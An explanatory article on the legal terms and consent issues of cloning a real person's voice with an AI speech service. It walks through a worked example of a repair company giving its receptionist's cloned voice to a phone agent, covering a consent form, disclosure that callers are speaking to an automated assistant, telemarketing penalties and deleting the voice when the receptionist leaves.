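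xAI's business terms leave most of the legal risk with the customer. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27, the customer promises that, to the best of its knowledge, it has every right and consent needed for the material it submits. It must also decide for itself whether submitting someone's personal data is legal. It may not pass off the output as human-made. The acceptable use policy adds bans on deceptively impersonating a real person, violating anyone's right to publicity, and stripping out watermarks.

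If a speaker sues xAI over a clone made without permission, the customer has to pay xAI's legal costs and any damages. This obligation has no cap, although the terms limit most other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An author who spends $7.43 on the speech for a ten-hour audiobook could, in principle, have to pay for an entire lawsuit. xAI promises to defend customers against some intellectual-property claims, but not those that arise from the customer's own input, which would include the voice recording.

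In one clause, customers promise not to intentionally submit personal data except through xAI's Zero Data Retention service, which deletes everything within an hour of completing a request. This is hard to reconcile with Custom Voices, because a recording of a named employee is almost certainly personal data and a custom voice works only if xAI keeps that recording. Breaking the promise makes the customer liable for xAI's costs. Although xAI surely doesn't intend every Custom Voices customer to be in breach, a company should ask xAI to confirm in its contract that the clause doesn't apply to voice samples.

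The terms also bar class actions and send disputes to courts in Wichita County, Texas. These rules bind the customer, but a speaker who never agreed to the terms could probably still sue elsewhere.

### Example: an employee's voice on the phone

Suppose a heating-repair company in Sacramento wants its AI phone agent to sound like its receptionist. The agent will answer calls after 6 p.m. and phone customers to remind them of appointments.

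#### Before the recording

The company writes a consent form that is separate from the employment contract. A lawyer should check the final version, but it could include the following terms, in which the fee and time limits are invented:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Answering calls after 6 p.m. and reminding customers about booked visits |
| Excluded uses | Advertising, sales calls and anything said in the receptionist's own name |
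| Who receives the recording | xAI, which stores it to produce the voice |
| Length | One year, or until the receptionist leaves the company, if sooner |
| Payment | $1,000 a year on top of wages |
| Withdrawal | The company stops using the voice within seven days of a written request |
| Deletion | The company deletes the voice, the recordings and all saved audio within seven days of the end date |

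The form lists specific uses because the clone will do work the receptionist might otherwise have done, so California's contract law may apply. It also borrows from Illinois's rules by stating the purpose, the length and what happens to the data. California doesn't require that exact notice, but the notice covers what an employee is most likely to ask.

The receptionist should be free to refuse without losing hours or pay. Illinois lets employers require a release as a condition of employment, but consent given under pressure would be poor evidence in a dispute. After signing the form, the receptionist reads xAI's passphrase and records the sample. The company files the form with the voice ID and the date.

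#### When the agent goes live

The agent opens with "Hello, this is the automated assistant at the heating company." It leaves out the receptionist's name because callers who heard it might think they had reached a person, which could breach xAI's terms.

Reminder calls need the customer's consent. Someone who gives a mobile number when booking a repair has generally agreed to calls about that repair, so the booking record is the evidence to keep. Suppose a manager then adds a discount offer to 300 of the reminders. Those are now marketing calls, and the company has no written consent for them:

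- If each call is one violation: 300 × $500 = $150,000
- If the violations were deliberate: 300 × $1,500 = $450,000

The offer also breaks the agreement with the receptionist, which excludes sales calls. To prevent both problems, anyone changing the agent's script should first have to check the new wording against the consent form and the booking records.

#### When the receptionist leaves

The permission ends on the receptionist's last day. If the company wants to keep the voice, the two sides need to sign a new agreement, with new payment, before then. Otherwise, the company should:

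1. Switch the agent to a built-in voice and make a test call.
2. Delete the custom voice from its xAI account.
3. Delete its own copies of the recording and any speech it has saved, including voicemail greetings and reminders waiting to go out.
4. Tell the receptionist in writing that it has done this, and keep the signed form and the deletion date on file.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong because the hold message is an audio file on the company's phone system, and it will keep playing in the receptionist's voice after xAI deletes the clone.
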